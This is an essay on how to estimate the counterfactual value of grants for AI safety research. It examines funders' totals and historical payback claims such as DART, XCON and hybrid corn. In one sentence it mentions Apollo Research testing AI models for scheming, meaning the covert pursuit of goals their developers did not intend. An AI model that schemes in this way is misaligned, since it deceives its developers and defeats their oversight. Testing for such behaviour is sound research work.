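# Estimating the counterfactual value of funding AI safety research

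## What is the counterfactual value of a research grant?

The counterfactual value of a research grant is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. Economists have long asked this question about public spending on science, where a subsidy may pay for new work or for work that a university or company would have done anyway. The question has become pressing for AI safety research, which aims to reduce serious harm from AI systems. A handful of funders now give it large and fast-growing sums, and almost none of the benefit is reflected in prices or sales.

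Suppose a foundation gives a university group $500,000 for a two-year study, and the results are worth $2 million to society. If nobody else would have paid, the grant adds the full $2 million. If another funder would have paid for the same study at the same time, the grant adds only the value of whatever that funder does with the $500,000 it kept, which could be a study just as good or nothing much. If the other funder would have paid a year later, the grant brings the results forward by a year, which is usually worth something but much less than $2 million.

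### Additionality, displacement and attribution

Additionality is the share of the funded work that nobody would have done without the grant. Sometimes it is clearly high. *Regranting in 2026*, a fundraising post by Manifund, which gives individual researchers budgets to hand out, describes a 2023 payment of $7,200 to Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. The money covered five weeks of research when Long would otherwise have been applying for jobs, so nearly all of that work looks additional.

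The same post lists a $335,000 grant to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend). Apollo had already received $2 million from two other funders and would have existed without this grant. The additional work is therefore whatever Apollo did with the last seventh of its early funding, perhaps making an extra hire or operating for a few more months. Manifund rates this grant as less exciting than some of its others for this reason. Estimating additionality requires its own methods because nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant.

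Displacement is the loss of other useful work because a grant draws away people or leads other funders to withdraw. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 update from the field's largest philanthropic funder (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes encouraging grantees to spend more on salaries to compete for top talent, and expresses hope that more AI company staff will leave to start their own projects. Both may be good policy, but they can also draw people away from other useful work, and grant budgets don't record that loss. Suppose a new institute hires four researchers, two of them from the safety team of a company that does not replace them. The institute will report the work of four people, but the field has gained the work of two, plus or minus any difference in usefulness between the other two's new work and their old work.

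A large gift can also displace other donors' money. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell, which evaluates charities in global health. The commentary *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* pointed out that this has implications for other donors. If some of them now give elsewhere, the value of the gift depends partly on where their money goes.

Attribution means dividing the credit for a result among the people, funders and earlier discoveries that contributed to it. It is easy to confuse with counterfactual value, and the difference matters for Manifund's favourite success. In August 2023 four of its regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Resolution works on alignment, the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Coefficient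 Giving has since granted Resolution $160 million. Manifund treats the early grant like a founder's stake in a company, calculates that the stake has grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, and concludes that this alone more than repays the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting.

That conclusion does not follow, because the $160 million is money a funder has committed and has not yet benefited anyone. The calculation therefore counts a cost as a return. It also does not establish whether Timaeus would have found $143,000 elsewhere in 2023. The later grant is evidence that a well-informed funder thought highly of the people involved, but it is not an estimate of what the early grant added.

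The counterfactual values of a project's funders, unlike shares of credit, don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose a project needs $1 million, would achieve nothing with half that, and has two funders with $500,000 each. The project depends on both funders, so each one's counterfactual value is the whole project, and the total is 200%. If instead either funder would have paid for everything without the other, neither has added anything to this project, and the total is zero. Shared funding is common in AI safety. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the supporters of one research nonprofit. If each of them counted all of FAR.AI's output as its own result, the field would look several times as productive as it is.

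### Average and marginal return

The average return is the total benefit so far divided by the total spent. The marginal return is the benefit of the next dollar. Suppose the first $10 million spent on a field went to the best ideas and the people most eager to work on them, and produced $100 million of benefit, or $10 per dollar. The next $10 million might produce only $5 million of benefit. The average return on the full $20 million would still look good, at $5.25 per dollar, even though the second $10 million returned only $0.50 per dollar.

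A funder's published threshold for grants is effectively a guess at its marginal return, because the threshold is the value of the weakest grant it would still make. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, GiveWell lowered its threshold in 2026 from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times, and Coefficient Giving lowered its own from 2,000 to 1,000 (the two use different benchmarks). The last dollar each funder grants now does less good than before, although its best grants are as good as they were.

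These thresholds concern global health, but AI safety funding has grown even more abruptly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Even a perfect evaluation of the 2024 grants would be weak evidence about the value of the billionth dollar. It is hard to say how far the marginal return has fallen. Coefficient Giving reports that it still turns down good proposals and that staff time is its main constraint, which suggests that fundable projects have not run out, though this is a funder's judgement of its own grants. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each grantmaker knows a limited number of people and subjects. This is plausible, and it would mean that the marginal return depends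 on who distributes the money as well as how much there is. Manifund supports its argument with a list of past successes, which cannot establish how well the typical new grantmaker would do.

### Benefit-cost ratio and internal rate of return

Economists usually report the payoff of research as either a benefit-cost ratio or an internal rate of return. The benefit-cost ratio is the present value of the benefits divided by the present value of the costs. To calculate present value, economists discount future sums at a chosen yearly rate, so that later sums count for less. The internal rate of return is the yearly discount rate at which the present values of the benefits and costs are equal.

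If a project costs $100,000 today and saves AI developers $200,000 five years from now, the saving is worth 200,000 / 1.05⁵, or about $156,700, today at a 5% discount rate. The benefit-cost ratio is therefore 1.57. The internal rate of return is 14.9%, the *r* that solves 100,000 × (1 + *r*)⁵ = 200,000.

The benefit-cost ratio falls as the discount rate rises, to 1.24 at 10% and 1 at 14.9%. The internal rate of return is convenient to quote because it doesn't require choosing a discount rate, but it ignores how long the money earns that return. A second project that turns $100,000 into $120,000 after one year has an internal rate of return of 20%, higher than the first project's 14.9%, but its benefit-cost ratio at a 5% discount rate is lower, at 1.14. A funder who discounts at 5% and can afford only one project should take the first, because it leaves society about $57,000 better off in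 today's money, compared with $14,000 for the second.

The benefit-cost ratio and the internal rate of return reflect the counterfactual only if the analyst subtracts the benefits that would have occurred without the grant. If half of the first project's saving would have happened anyway, at no cost to anyone else, the grant added $100,000 of benefit rather than $200,000. The benefit-cost ratio then falls from 1.57 to 0.78, and the internal rate of return falls from 14.9% to zero.

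### From a grant to lower risk

With AI safety research most of the hoped-for benefit is harm that does not happen, and a lot has to go right between the cheque and the avoided harm. The money has to pay for research that nobody would otherwise have done. The research has to produce a usable result, AI developers have to adopt it, and the adopted result has to lower the risk of serious harm. One can write this chain as a product:

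**reduction in risk = M × k × a × p × u × e**

- *M* is the grant in dollars.
- *k* is the amount of research a dollar pays for, in years of a researcher's work.
- *a* is additionality, after subtracting displaced work.
- *p* is the number of usable results per research year.
- *u* is the chance that developers adopt a usable result.
- *e* is the fall in the probability of serious harm from one adopted result, compared with whatever the developers would have used instead.

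Here is the formula with invented numbers. A grant of $1 million pays for four research years at $250,000 each. Half of that work is additional, which leaves two years. At one usable result per ten research years, the grant yields 0.2 usable results on average. Developers adopt a quarter of usable results, so the grant yields 0.05 adopted results on average. If each adopted result lowers the probability of some catastrophe by one in 10,000, the grant lowers it by five in a million. Whether that is a lot depends on how much money a reduction in risk is worth, which is a separate problem.

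The calculation is simple, but its inputs are uncertain. If *p*, *u* and *e* could each be three times higher or lower than the guess, the answer could be 27 times higher or lower.

Only the early factors are easy to observe. The funder knows *M* exactly, and the grantee's budget gives *k*. Papers, code and datasets are public, though deciding which of them are usable takes judgement. Adoption is partly visible, when companies say what they use. Additionality can only be estimated, and so can *e*, because it concerns the probability of events that mostly have not happened.

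One of Manifund's smallest grants can be traced unusually far, from the money to the result to its adoption. In July 2023 Manifund regrantors gave Neuronpedia $2,500, its first funding. Neuronpedia began as a game and became open-source infrastructure for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use it. Because the grant was the project's first funding, it likely had some counterfactual effect, although other funders gave later and might have stepped in. There is no data on how much safer Neuronpedia has made any AI system.

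Applying the formula to averages can also mislead, because its factors can be correlated. Developers tend to adopt work that is close to their own needs, which is also the work they would most likely have funded themselves. Suppose a portfolio has equal numbers of two kinds of project. One kind has additionality of 0.9 and a 0.1 chance of adoption, and the other has additionality of 0.1 and a 0.9 chance of adoption. Each factor averages 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25, but the product for every project is 0.09. Using field-wide averages would therefore overstate the portfolio's value almost threefold.

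The chain is simplified in other ways too. A grant can train people whose best work comes later, or inform a regulator instead of a developer. Some safety research may also speed up the development of dangerous systems, in which case *e* could be negative.

### What counts as AI safety research, and who pays for it

AI safety research includes alignment, interpretability, testing models for dangerous abilities, and robustness (making systems behave reliably under unusual or hostile conditions). The field has no sharp boundaries, and each organisation defines it to suit its purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, counts published work that could plausibly help avert large-scale risks from misalignment or misuse, and excludes papers on hallucinations. Coefficient Giving's figures combine technical safety with security and fieldbuilding (recruiting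 and training people). The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, includes developing industry standards in its work on model safety.

Philanthropy is the easiest part of the funding to count. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in mid-2026, lists eleven funders, with best guesses where no official figure exists. Its rows add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. These are the five largest:

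| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | In line with the funder's own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate from grants announced so far and overall plans |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Planned giving for the year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Middle of an announced range |

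The total depends heavily on which grants are counted. The bulletin puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 funding at $400 million because it adds up all the public grants of two funds. Coefficient Giving's own count of technical safety, security and fieldbuilding is $351 million. The OpenAI Foundation's row is even broader. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants across biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people, but did not say how much would go to each. Without that row, the 2026 total falls to about $1.5 billion. A total for technical research alone would be lower still, but the largest funder does not publish the breakdown needed to calculate it.

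Timing and double counting also distort the totals. A commitment made in 2026 may pay for work until 2029, so the $1 billion doesn't measure research done in 2026. Coefficient Giving approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which gathers data on AI progress. Some money also appears twice, once when a donor gives it to an intermediary and again when the intermediary passes it on. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organization directed over $200 million across all causes that year from donors other than Good Ventures, its main backer.

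Governments also give, though the British example is small by comparison. The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, began in July 2025 with £15 million, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million (about $36 million), according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute says the first round funded over 60 projects, with up to £1 million available to each. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the fund, so a careless total would count that sum as both government and company funding.

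The main unknown is how much AI companies spend on their own safety research. The Future of Life Institute asked them how many full-time technical staff their safety teams had. Of the five companies that returned the survey, only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. Olson (2026) roughly estimates in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

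Publication counts are a poor substitute for budget figures. Future of Life Institute counts 46 relevant pieces of research from Anthropic between 2023 and May 2026, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI, but a paper can take two people a month or twenty people a year. In *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, Finke (2026) had an AI model sort the titles of the three companies' publications and found a falling safety share at Anthropic. Commenters objected that the count missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog. They also raised what seems a decisive objection, that companies publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable, so nobody can work out the true share from public data.

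Still, company spending on safety research could be large. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If, for illustration, 2% of that went to safety research, it would come to $200 million in three months, more than Coefficient Giving committed in all of 2024. Companies also support outside researchers in ways that may not show up in dollar totals. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), for example, offers credits worth up to $50,000 per grant.

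Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole, provided Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. If even a small part of that reaches AI safety, a project that could wait two years might find another funder by then, so funding it now would mainly make it happen two years sooner. For grants that build organisations, however, Coefficient Giving holds that a dollar now is worth more than a dollar in two years, because hiring and planning take calendar time. Together, these points suggest that a funder should ask how much would be lost by delaying each proposal.

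## What do famous claims about the payback of AI research show?

The US government has funded AI research since the 1950s, and the best-known claim that this research repaid its cost concerns the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART). American military planners used this program around the 1991 Gulf War to work out how to move troops and equipment to Saudi Arabia. Supporters of AI research have often said that DART repaid everything the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, had spent on AI in thirty years. If they are right, a single success can justify decades of speculative funding, and many funders of AI safety research are hoping for something similar.

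### Where the DART claim comes from

An early version of the claim is in a footnote to *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems* (1994), by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI, the field's scientific society, held a meeting that April to help DARPA, then called ARPA, choose what AI research to fund next. The footnote mentions that ARPA had won an award for DART, and that somebody had quoted Victor Reis, the agency's director at the time, as saying that DART justified ARPA's entire investment in AI. It does not identify who quoted him, or where.

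The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, repeats the remark and cites the society's report for it. Waltz (1996), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had already given a stronger version, writing that according to DARPA the program had "completely repaid its three decades of investment in AI research". Hedberg's 2002 article on DART in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* also attributes the payback claim to Reis. Later retellings, including Wikipedia's, date the payback to 1995.

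"Justified" and "repaid" are different claims. A general might think DART justified the spending because it helped win a war, without believing it saved any particular sum. The 1995 date is also doubtful. Reis (2007) recalled in an interview that he ran DARPA until Thanksgiving 1991, and his remark was in print by September 1994, so he cannot have been describing savings that had built up by 1995.

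AAAI, the National Research Council and Waltz give no calculation, and a search elsewhere found none. DARPA may have made an internal estimate, but if so it is hard to find.

The people who repeated the claim also had reasons to like it. The society was making a case for more AI research. Steve Cross, whose 1990 proposal had launched the project behind DART, was one of the two ARPA officials who suggested the society's 1994 meeting. Waltz was the society's president-elect, and he argues in his essay for sustained federal funding. The claim may still be true, but it spread among advocates without anyone showing the calculation. *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense*, a recent article by Pyati for an association of research universities, still cites DART as a military use of AI research but leaves out the payback.

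### How much DART would have had to save

DARPA spent about $735 million on AI research from 1984 to 1988, according to National Research Council tables, with $177 million going to basic research and $559 million to applied research. The thirty-year total must be larger, though the early years add little. In the 1960s, for example, AI received about a third of the $2.3 million annual budget of Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT, and DARPA's speech recognition program of the 1970s cost $3 million a year.

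On the other hand, $735 million may overstate what DARPA spent on AI itself. It includes money from the Strategic Computing Program, which paid for chips and parallel computers as well as AI software. DARPA spent over $1 billion on that program between 1983 and 1993, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The National Research Council calls the budget categories somewhat arbitrary. In its tables, $435 million of the AI funding for 1984–88 came from the program, and subtracting that leaves about $300 million.

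A typical airlift mission to the Gulf took three days, burned almost a million pounds of fuel and cost $280,000, according to *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift*. By August 1991 the Military Airlift Command had flown more than 25,000 missions, including those that brought the troops home, so the whole airlift cost about $7 billion. To save $735 million on the airlift, DART would have had to eliminate about 2,600 missions ($735 million / $280,000), or roughly a tenth of the total.

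The answer depends on which costs DART has to repay. The last row of the table below adds interest up to 1991.

| DARPA's AI spending, 1984–88 | Amount | Missions to avoid | As a share of 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Strategic Computing | $300M | 1,100 | 4% |
| With Strategic Computing | $735M | 2,600 | 11% |
| With Strategic Computing, plus 5% a year to 1991 | $920M | 3,300 | 13% |

DART arrived too late to save many of these missions. The Transportation Command, which runs military transport in wartime, sent a prototype to Europe in November 1990, three months after the deployment began. *Desert Shield/Storm* (1992), a review by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, lists monthly figures that total about 18,000 missions from August 1990 to March 1991, about 11,600 of them from December on. Saving 2,600 missions in those last four months would have meant saving one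 for every four or five that flew. If DART also helped with the journey home, the ratio would be closer to one for every seven.

The Military Airlift Command scheduled the flights with a different program, the Airlift Deployment Analysis System (ADANS), which it developed with Oak Ridge National Laboratory during the crisis. DART was used for higher-level planning, which covered the list of which units should go when and whether the available ships and aircraft could carry them. A better list could still have reduced the number of flights needed, since GAO found that wrong data about units and cargo led to inefficient use of aircraft.

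There was certainly waste to eliminate. *So Many, So Much, So Far, So Fast* (Matthews and Holt, 1995), a history of the Transportation Command in the Gulf War, describes two airliners that flew to a base in South Carolina to collect troops when there were passengers for only one. It also reports that the 101st Airborne Division cancelled 53 missions in the first three days of September 1990. Even if all 53 had flown for nothing, at $280,000 each they would have cost about $15 million, or 2% of $735 million. Both episodes also happened before DART was deployed.

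So DART is unlikely to have repaid DARPA through the airlift alone. The lowest figure in the table is not absurd, but it covers only five of the thirty years and leaves out the largest program.

This check has serious limits. Ships carried about 85% of the dry cargo, and planners used DART to track how many ships they needed, so DART may have saved more at sea than in the air. Planners also kept using it after the war, in exercises and other crises, and any savings from those years would add to the total. The check could also overstate the savings, because $280,000 is a typical cost, and cancelling a flight may not save all of it if the Air Force has to pay the crew anyway.

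Speed is the hardest benefit to value. If Iraq had attacked Saudi Arabia in the autumn of 1990, getting an armoured division there a week earlier could have been worth more than everything DARPA had ever spent on AI. Iraq did not attack, and GAO notes that this gave the Transportation Command more than five months to sort out its problems. But nobody knew at the time that Iraq would not attack, so extra speed had some value as insurance. Reis may have been thinking of something like this, in which case "justified" was the right word and counting flights cannot refute his claim. No one, including Reis, seems to have published an estimate of how much time DART saved.

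### What planners would have done without DART

DART did make planning faster. A deployment plan is a large database that lists each unit, its cargo, the ports it will use and when it must arrive. A planner could open this database in DART, change some entries, simulate the movement of the ships and aircraft, see on a graph which units would arrive late, and try again. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992), the developers' own account of the program, says that each round of these steps had often taken days and now took minutes.

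According to the same document, DART's planning functions "are not new capabilities", because other systems already performed all the major ones to some extent. Planners lacked modern equipment, such as workstations, relational databases and graphical displays. Businesses and universities already had these, but the Pentagon's slow purchasing had kept them from its planners. DART's simulations came partly from an existing model called RAPIDSIM, which the developers made much easier to run.

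Two other sources support this account. *Army Experiences with Deployment Planning in Operation Desert Shield*, a RAND Corporation study by Stucker and Kameny (1993), reports that DARPA and an Air Force laboratory had just assembled DART from off-the-shelf hardware and software to show the Transportation Command what current computers could do. Matthews and Holt add that DART contained parts of the next version of the military's main planning system, the Joint Operation Planning and Execution System (JOPES), and that this version was due for release anyway.

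Without DART, the planners would probably have had similar tools later, though the delay is hard to estimate and could have been short. During the same operation, the Transportation Command (USTRANSCOM) rushed another program into use, the Flow and Analysis System for USTRANSCOM (FAST), which could estimate transport needs and arrival dates within two to four hours. Berliner and colleagues describe DART and a related program, JFAST, as the new systems that let planners revise and test a plan quickly. If JFAST alone would have been enough, DART's counterfactual value in the war was only its advantage over JFAST.

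The timing also bears on how much DART could have helped. By the end of August 1990, planners had built the first useful database of the deployment, according to Stucker and Kameny. By the end of October, aircraft had carried about 179,000 passengers to the region, more than a third of the total carried by the following March. DART could have helped most in the second phase, which moved heavy forces from Germany. But the Transportation Command had judged that move feasible several weeks before President Bush announced it on 8 November, and DART's first test report and user's manual are dated 16 November.

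Accounts differ on what DART did in the second phase. Matthews and Holt write that the European Command used it to modify the deployment data and develop courses of action. They say it was so successful that the Transportation Command planned to use it for the return home and offer it to other commands. Stucker and Kameny say in a footnote that DART was useful for tracking the number of ships required and handy for making daily backups of part of the database. Neither source is ideal, because Matthews and Holt were the Transportation Command's own historians, and Stucker and Kameny's RAND study was about the Army, so they may have missed what DART did elsewhere.

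A before-and-after comparison would not show how much the software helped, because the second phase was easier for other reasons. Stucker and Kameny point out that the Army staff in Europe included many people who knew JOPES, and that the situation in the Gulf was more stable by then. They also report that the Transportation Command named a different program among the major successes of this phase, one that supplied up-to-date lists of each unit's equipment. Even so, early estimates of the cargo from Europe were off by 5–10%, and much of it arrived weeks after the target date of 15 January. The delay was mainly political. The feasibility estimate had assumed that the move would start at once, and no software could make up the weeks before the announcement.

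It is also unclear how much of DART was AI. AAAI credits AI research with major contributions to it and singles out its planning techniques. The developers' reference list includes manuals for Common Lisp, which descends from the language John McCarthy created for AI research in the late 1950s, but also manuals for Sun's workstations and Oracle's database. DARPA's AI funding had probably trained some of the people who could put such a system together in a few weeks. That is a real contribution, but it does not mean AI research should get the credit for everything the system did.

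### XCON, NASA and the human genome

The savings from XCON, a program used at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, are easier to believe. Digital sold its VAX computers in thousands of combinations, and its staff had to check that every order included the right parts and that they fit together. John McDermott and his team at Carnegie Mellon University wrote XCON to do this checking. It was an expert system, which applies a large set of if-then rules taken from human specialists. Writers in the 1980s often put the savings at $25 million a year. In a 1989 article in *Communications of the ACM*, Barker and O'Connor estimated the net return from XCON and related programs at more than $40 million a year.

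This is a better case than DART because XCON did one task repeatedly for Digital, which could count its own errors. Digital had also tried and failed twice to automate the task with conventional programming, which is some evidence about the counterfactual. But the estimate still came from Digital, which had built its business around the program, and outsiders could not check it. XCON also needed constant upkeep, since its thousands of rules had to change whenever the products did.

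XCON's success is weak evidence about expert systems in general. The National Research Council reports that many companies announced substantial returns from expert systems, while others found theirs so brittle that a small change in practice made them useless. People remember the companies that announced returns. Waltz writes that later configuration programs were processing billions of dollars of orders a year, but the saving is the difference between the cost of handling those orders with the program and the cost of the next best method, which could be a small fraction of the orders' value.

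The 1976 estimate for the space agency NASA at least had a method. Chase Econometrics, an economic forecasting firm, fitted an equation relating productivity growth in the whole US economy to NASA's research spending, and concluded that the spending earned society a return of 43% a year. In a 1977 review titled *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending*, the General Accounting Office objected that the result was too sensitive to the choice of data and equation to support such a strong conclusion.

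NASA's budget rose steeply in the early 1960s and then fell, while American productivity grew quickly in the 1960s and slowed in the 1970s. An equation fitted to these figures can make this look like cause and effect, but oil prices, the Vietnam War and much else changed over the same years. With one country and one rise and fall in spending, there is no good way to separate their effects from NASA's. Economists have since found better ways to estimate the return on public research, although their results for defence research are weak.

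The largest of these figures is for the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA. In 2011 the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, reported that the US government's $3.8 billion (about $5.6 billion in 2010 dollars) had produced $796 billion of economic output, a return of 141 to 1. The foundation of Life Technologies, a company that sold DNA sequencing equipment, paid for the study. President Obama used a rounded version of the ratio in his 2013 State of the Union address.

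Battelle's ratio counts the total output of the genomics industry, its suppliers and the businesses where their employees spend their wages, so it is not a benefit-cost ratio. If a company spends $900,000 on parts and labour to make a sequencing machine and sells it for $1 million, Battelle's method counts the full $1 million and then adds the knock-on spending. But the engineers and materials could have made something else, so the gain to society is nearer to the $100,000 of profit, plus whatever the machine is worth to the buyer beyond its price. That extra value to the buyer could be very large if the machine leads to better medicine, and Battelle's total mostly leaves it out. The true return could therefore be high, but Battelle's figure of 141 doesn't measure it.

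The ratio also credits the project with an industry that would have existed in some form without it. A private company, Celera, was sequencing the genome at the same time and published its draft in the same week of 2001 as the public project. Celera used the public data, so it would have taken longer alone, but it probably would still have finished. As with DART, much of the project's value was in getting the result sooner.

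### The Lighthill report

Negative verdicts on AI research have not been better supported by evidence. In 1973 James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, surveyed the field for the British body that funded scientific research. He was sceptical of AI, especially robotics. According to the National Research Council, he had no expertise in AI and argued that its successes came from modelling work in older disciplines. His report contains no estimate of what the research had cost or what its results were worth.

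Even so, the report seems to have affected funding. According to the National Research Council, it prompted the Pentagon to review DARPA's AI program, after which DARPA shifted funds from robotics toward research with a defined military mission. That hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which had committed heavily to robots, although some of its work on planning and machine vision proved durable. The AI researcher Saul Amarel disagreed, maintaining that the report had made no difference in the United States.

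Lighthill and Reis both made judgements about attribution. Lighthill credited AI's successes to other fields, while Reis credited AI with a system made largely of standard components. Speech recognition shows how much an estimate of AI's payback can depend on such judgements. DARPA's speech program ran from 1971 to 1976 and ended without its planned second phase, partly because some of DARPA's own managers thought it had failed. Within that program, James Baker, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, built a system based on hidden Markov models, a statistical technique from outside AI. He and Janet Baker later founded Dragon Systems, which released a successful dictation program descended from this work in 1997.

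By Lighthill's reasoning, Dragon's product was a success for statistics. The National Research Council counts it as a return on DARPA's AI funding. Both descriptions are defensible, but a funder needs to know whether the Bakers would have built their system without DARPA's money, and if so, when.

### Errors that the cases share

People usually choose which success to cite after the results are known. Suppose an agency pays for 50 projects at $10 million each. One saves $150 million and the other 49 save $2 million each. Anyone who writes up the successful project will report a return of 15 to 1, even though the agency spent $500 million to save $248 million. DARPA's Strategic Computing Program had three showpiece goals: an assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving land vehicle and a system to manage naval air battles. Its contractors had trouble meeting the milestones, and nobody claims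 that those projects repaid thirty years of AI research. People make that claim about DART, which was not one of the goals.

Selection affects numbers as well as projects. If ten officials estimate the value of ten programs and some guess too high, speakers will quote the highest guess for decades. A famous figure is therefore more likely than a typical one to be an overestimate, even if all the officials were honest.

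Most of the figures are also gross, meaning they omit something that should be subtracted. For DART, that is the cost of building and running it, and the savings that FAST or JFAST would have made instead. For the genome project, it is the cost of the labour and materials used to produce the output, and the part of the industry that would have grown up anyway. These corrections can be large. If a program saves $100 million and costs $10 million to run, but a rival program would have saved a net $70 million, its counterfactual value is $20 million.

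The claim also gives DARPA all the credit, although earlier funders of AI could count DART as their own payback too. DARPA paid for most American AI research from the 1960s on, but it did not start the field. According to the National Research Council, the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 toward the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that helped launch it, IBM and Bell Laboratories supported some of the earliest work, and the Air Force and Navy paid for most of Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's research on problem solving.

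The historical evidence is mixed on whether other funders would have supported this research if DARPA had not. Waltz argues that industry's time horizons were too short for such work. In support of this view, in about 1960 an internal IBM report argued against broad support for AI, and government contracts later helped Dragon Systems survive its early years. But when DARPA stopped its speech program in 1976, IBM continued working on speech recognition and made important advances. DARPA's additionality was probably high for AI as a whole and lower for speech recognition, though nobody seems to have estimated either.

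The last error is failing to state a method. The Chase estimate for NASA was probably wrong, but the auditors could find out why because the firm had published its equation. Nobody can check the DART claim this way. The National Research Council calls the returns on public investment in AI "clearly enormous" a few paragraphs after observing that the benefits are difficult to measure. It may well be right, but its evidence is a list of products, patents, doctorates and market forecasts, and nobody can calculate a rate of return from these.

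The reasoning behind the DART claim has a good defence, however, because one large success can repay a whole portfolio. If a funder makes 100 grants of $1 million, 99 of them achieve nothing, and the last one produces $300 million of benefit that would not otherwise have occurred, the portfolio has returned three dollars for each dollar spent. The funder could not have known which grant would succeed, so the money spent on the 99 failures was part of the cost of finding it. Even so, a record with one success is a poor guide to the next 100 grants. The DART claim rightly compares DART's benefit with everything DARPA spent on AI, including the failures. Comparing it with DART's own small budget would have given a far higher ratio.

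DARPA's early AI funding may also have had returns that nobody would have cited in 1991. Pyati traces today's AI partly to 1980s neural network research that the Defense Department and two civilian agencies supported. The commercial value of that technology now far exceeds $735 million. Counting that value as a return would still require estimating how much later the technology would have arrived without public money, and subtracting the harm it may do, which AI safety funders are paying to prevent.

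Like the DART claim, Manifund's argument that one grant to Timaeus repaid all its regranting compares a single success with the cost of the whole program. This is the right comparison, but the argument still lacks an estimate of what the grant added.

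## How do economists estimate the return on public research?

Zvi Griliches, an economist at the University of Chicago, started this field with a 1958 study. Like the people who praised DART, he picked a single success, but he showed his calculation. Later economists have tried to avoid picking successes, either by comparing all of a country's research spending with all of its growth or by looking at how productivity changes after a government changes its research budgets.

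### Hybrid corn

Griliches (1958), in *Research Costs and Social Returns*, estimated the value to American society of the extra corn that farmers got from the same land by planting hybrid seed, and compared it with the cost of the research. Breeders make this seed by self-pollinating corn plants for four or more years, discarding the poor lines and crossing the best ones (Griliches, *Hybrid Corn*).

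Griliches needed a way to put a yearly value on better seed. *The benefits from agricultural research and development, innovation and productivity growth* describes the standard method, in which research makes a crop cheaper to grow, so its price falls and people buy more of it. The benefit is the combined gain to buyers and farmers. Griliches used a simplified version of this method.

Suppose better seed cuts the cost of growing a bushel from $1.15 to $1.00, and competition passes the whole saving on to buyers. Sales rise from 100 million bushels a year to 110 million. Buyers save 15 cents on each of the original 100 million bushels, or $15 million. They gain about half as much per bushel on the extra 10 million, because the most these buyers would pay ranges from $1.00 to almost $1.15. That adds $750,000, for a total of $15.75 million a year.

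Griliches included the costs of private research as well as public. Seed companies also did research, and crediting the government with their results would overstate the return on public money. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service warns about the same bias in later studies.

Griliches found that each dollar of research had earned society about $7 a year, forever. At a discount rate of 5%, $7 a year forever is worth $140 today, and he reported a benefit-cost ratio of about 150. He also calculated an internal rate of return of between 35% and 40%. People can therefore report the same result as "700% a year", "150 to 1" or "less than 40% a year". The internal rate is so much lower because most of the benefits came long after the early research, and the calculation discounts them at 35–40% a year.

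Griliches warned that hybrid corn was one of the great successes of the century, and that a full account would have to include the research that failed, as an oil company's accounts include its dry wells. But at his ratio of 150 to 1, the benefits of hybrid corn could have covered its own cost and that of 149 equally expensive programs that achieved nothing.

The counterfactual is a separate problem. In *The political economy of hybrid corn* (1986), Berlan and Lewontin criticise economists for crediting hybrids with gains that ordinary breeding might have produced. From 1937 to 1945, when many farmers were switching to hybrids, corn yields rose by 2.8% a year, but wheat yields rose by 4.4% a year without any hybrids. The comparison is crude, since weather and fertiliser can affect the two crops differently, but it suggests that corn yields would have risen even without hybrids, so the ratio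 of 150 is probably too high.

### All research at once

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid having to choose which successes to count. They compare the cost of all US research and development, public and private, including the failures, with the benefits of all the growth in output per person.

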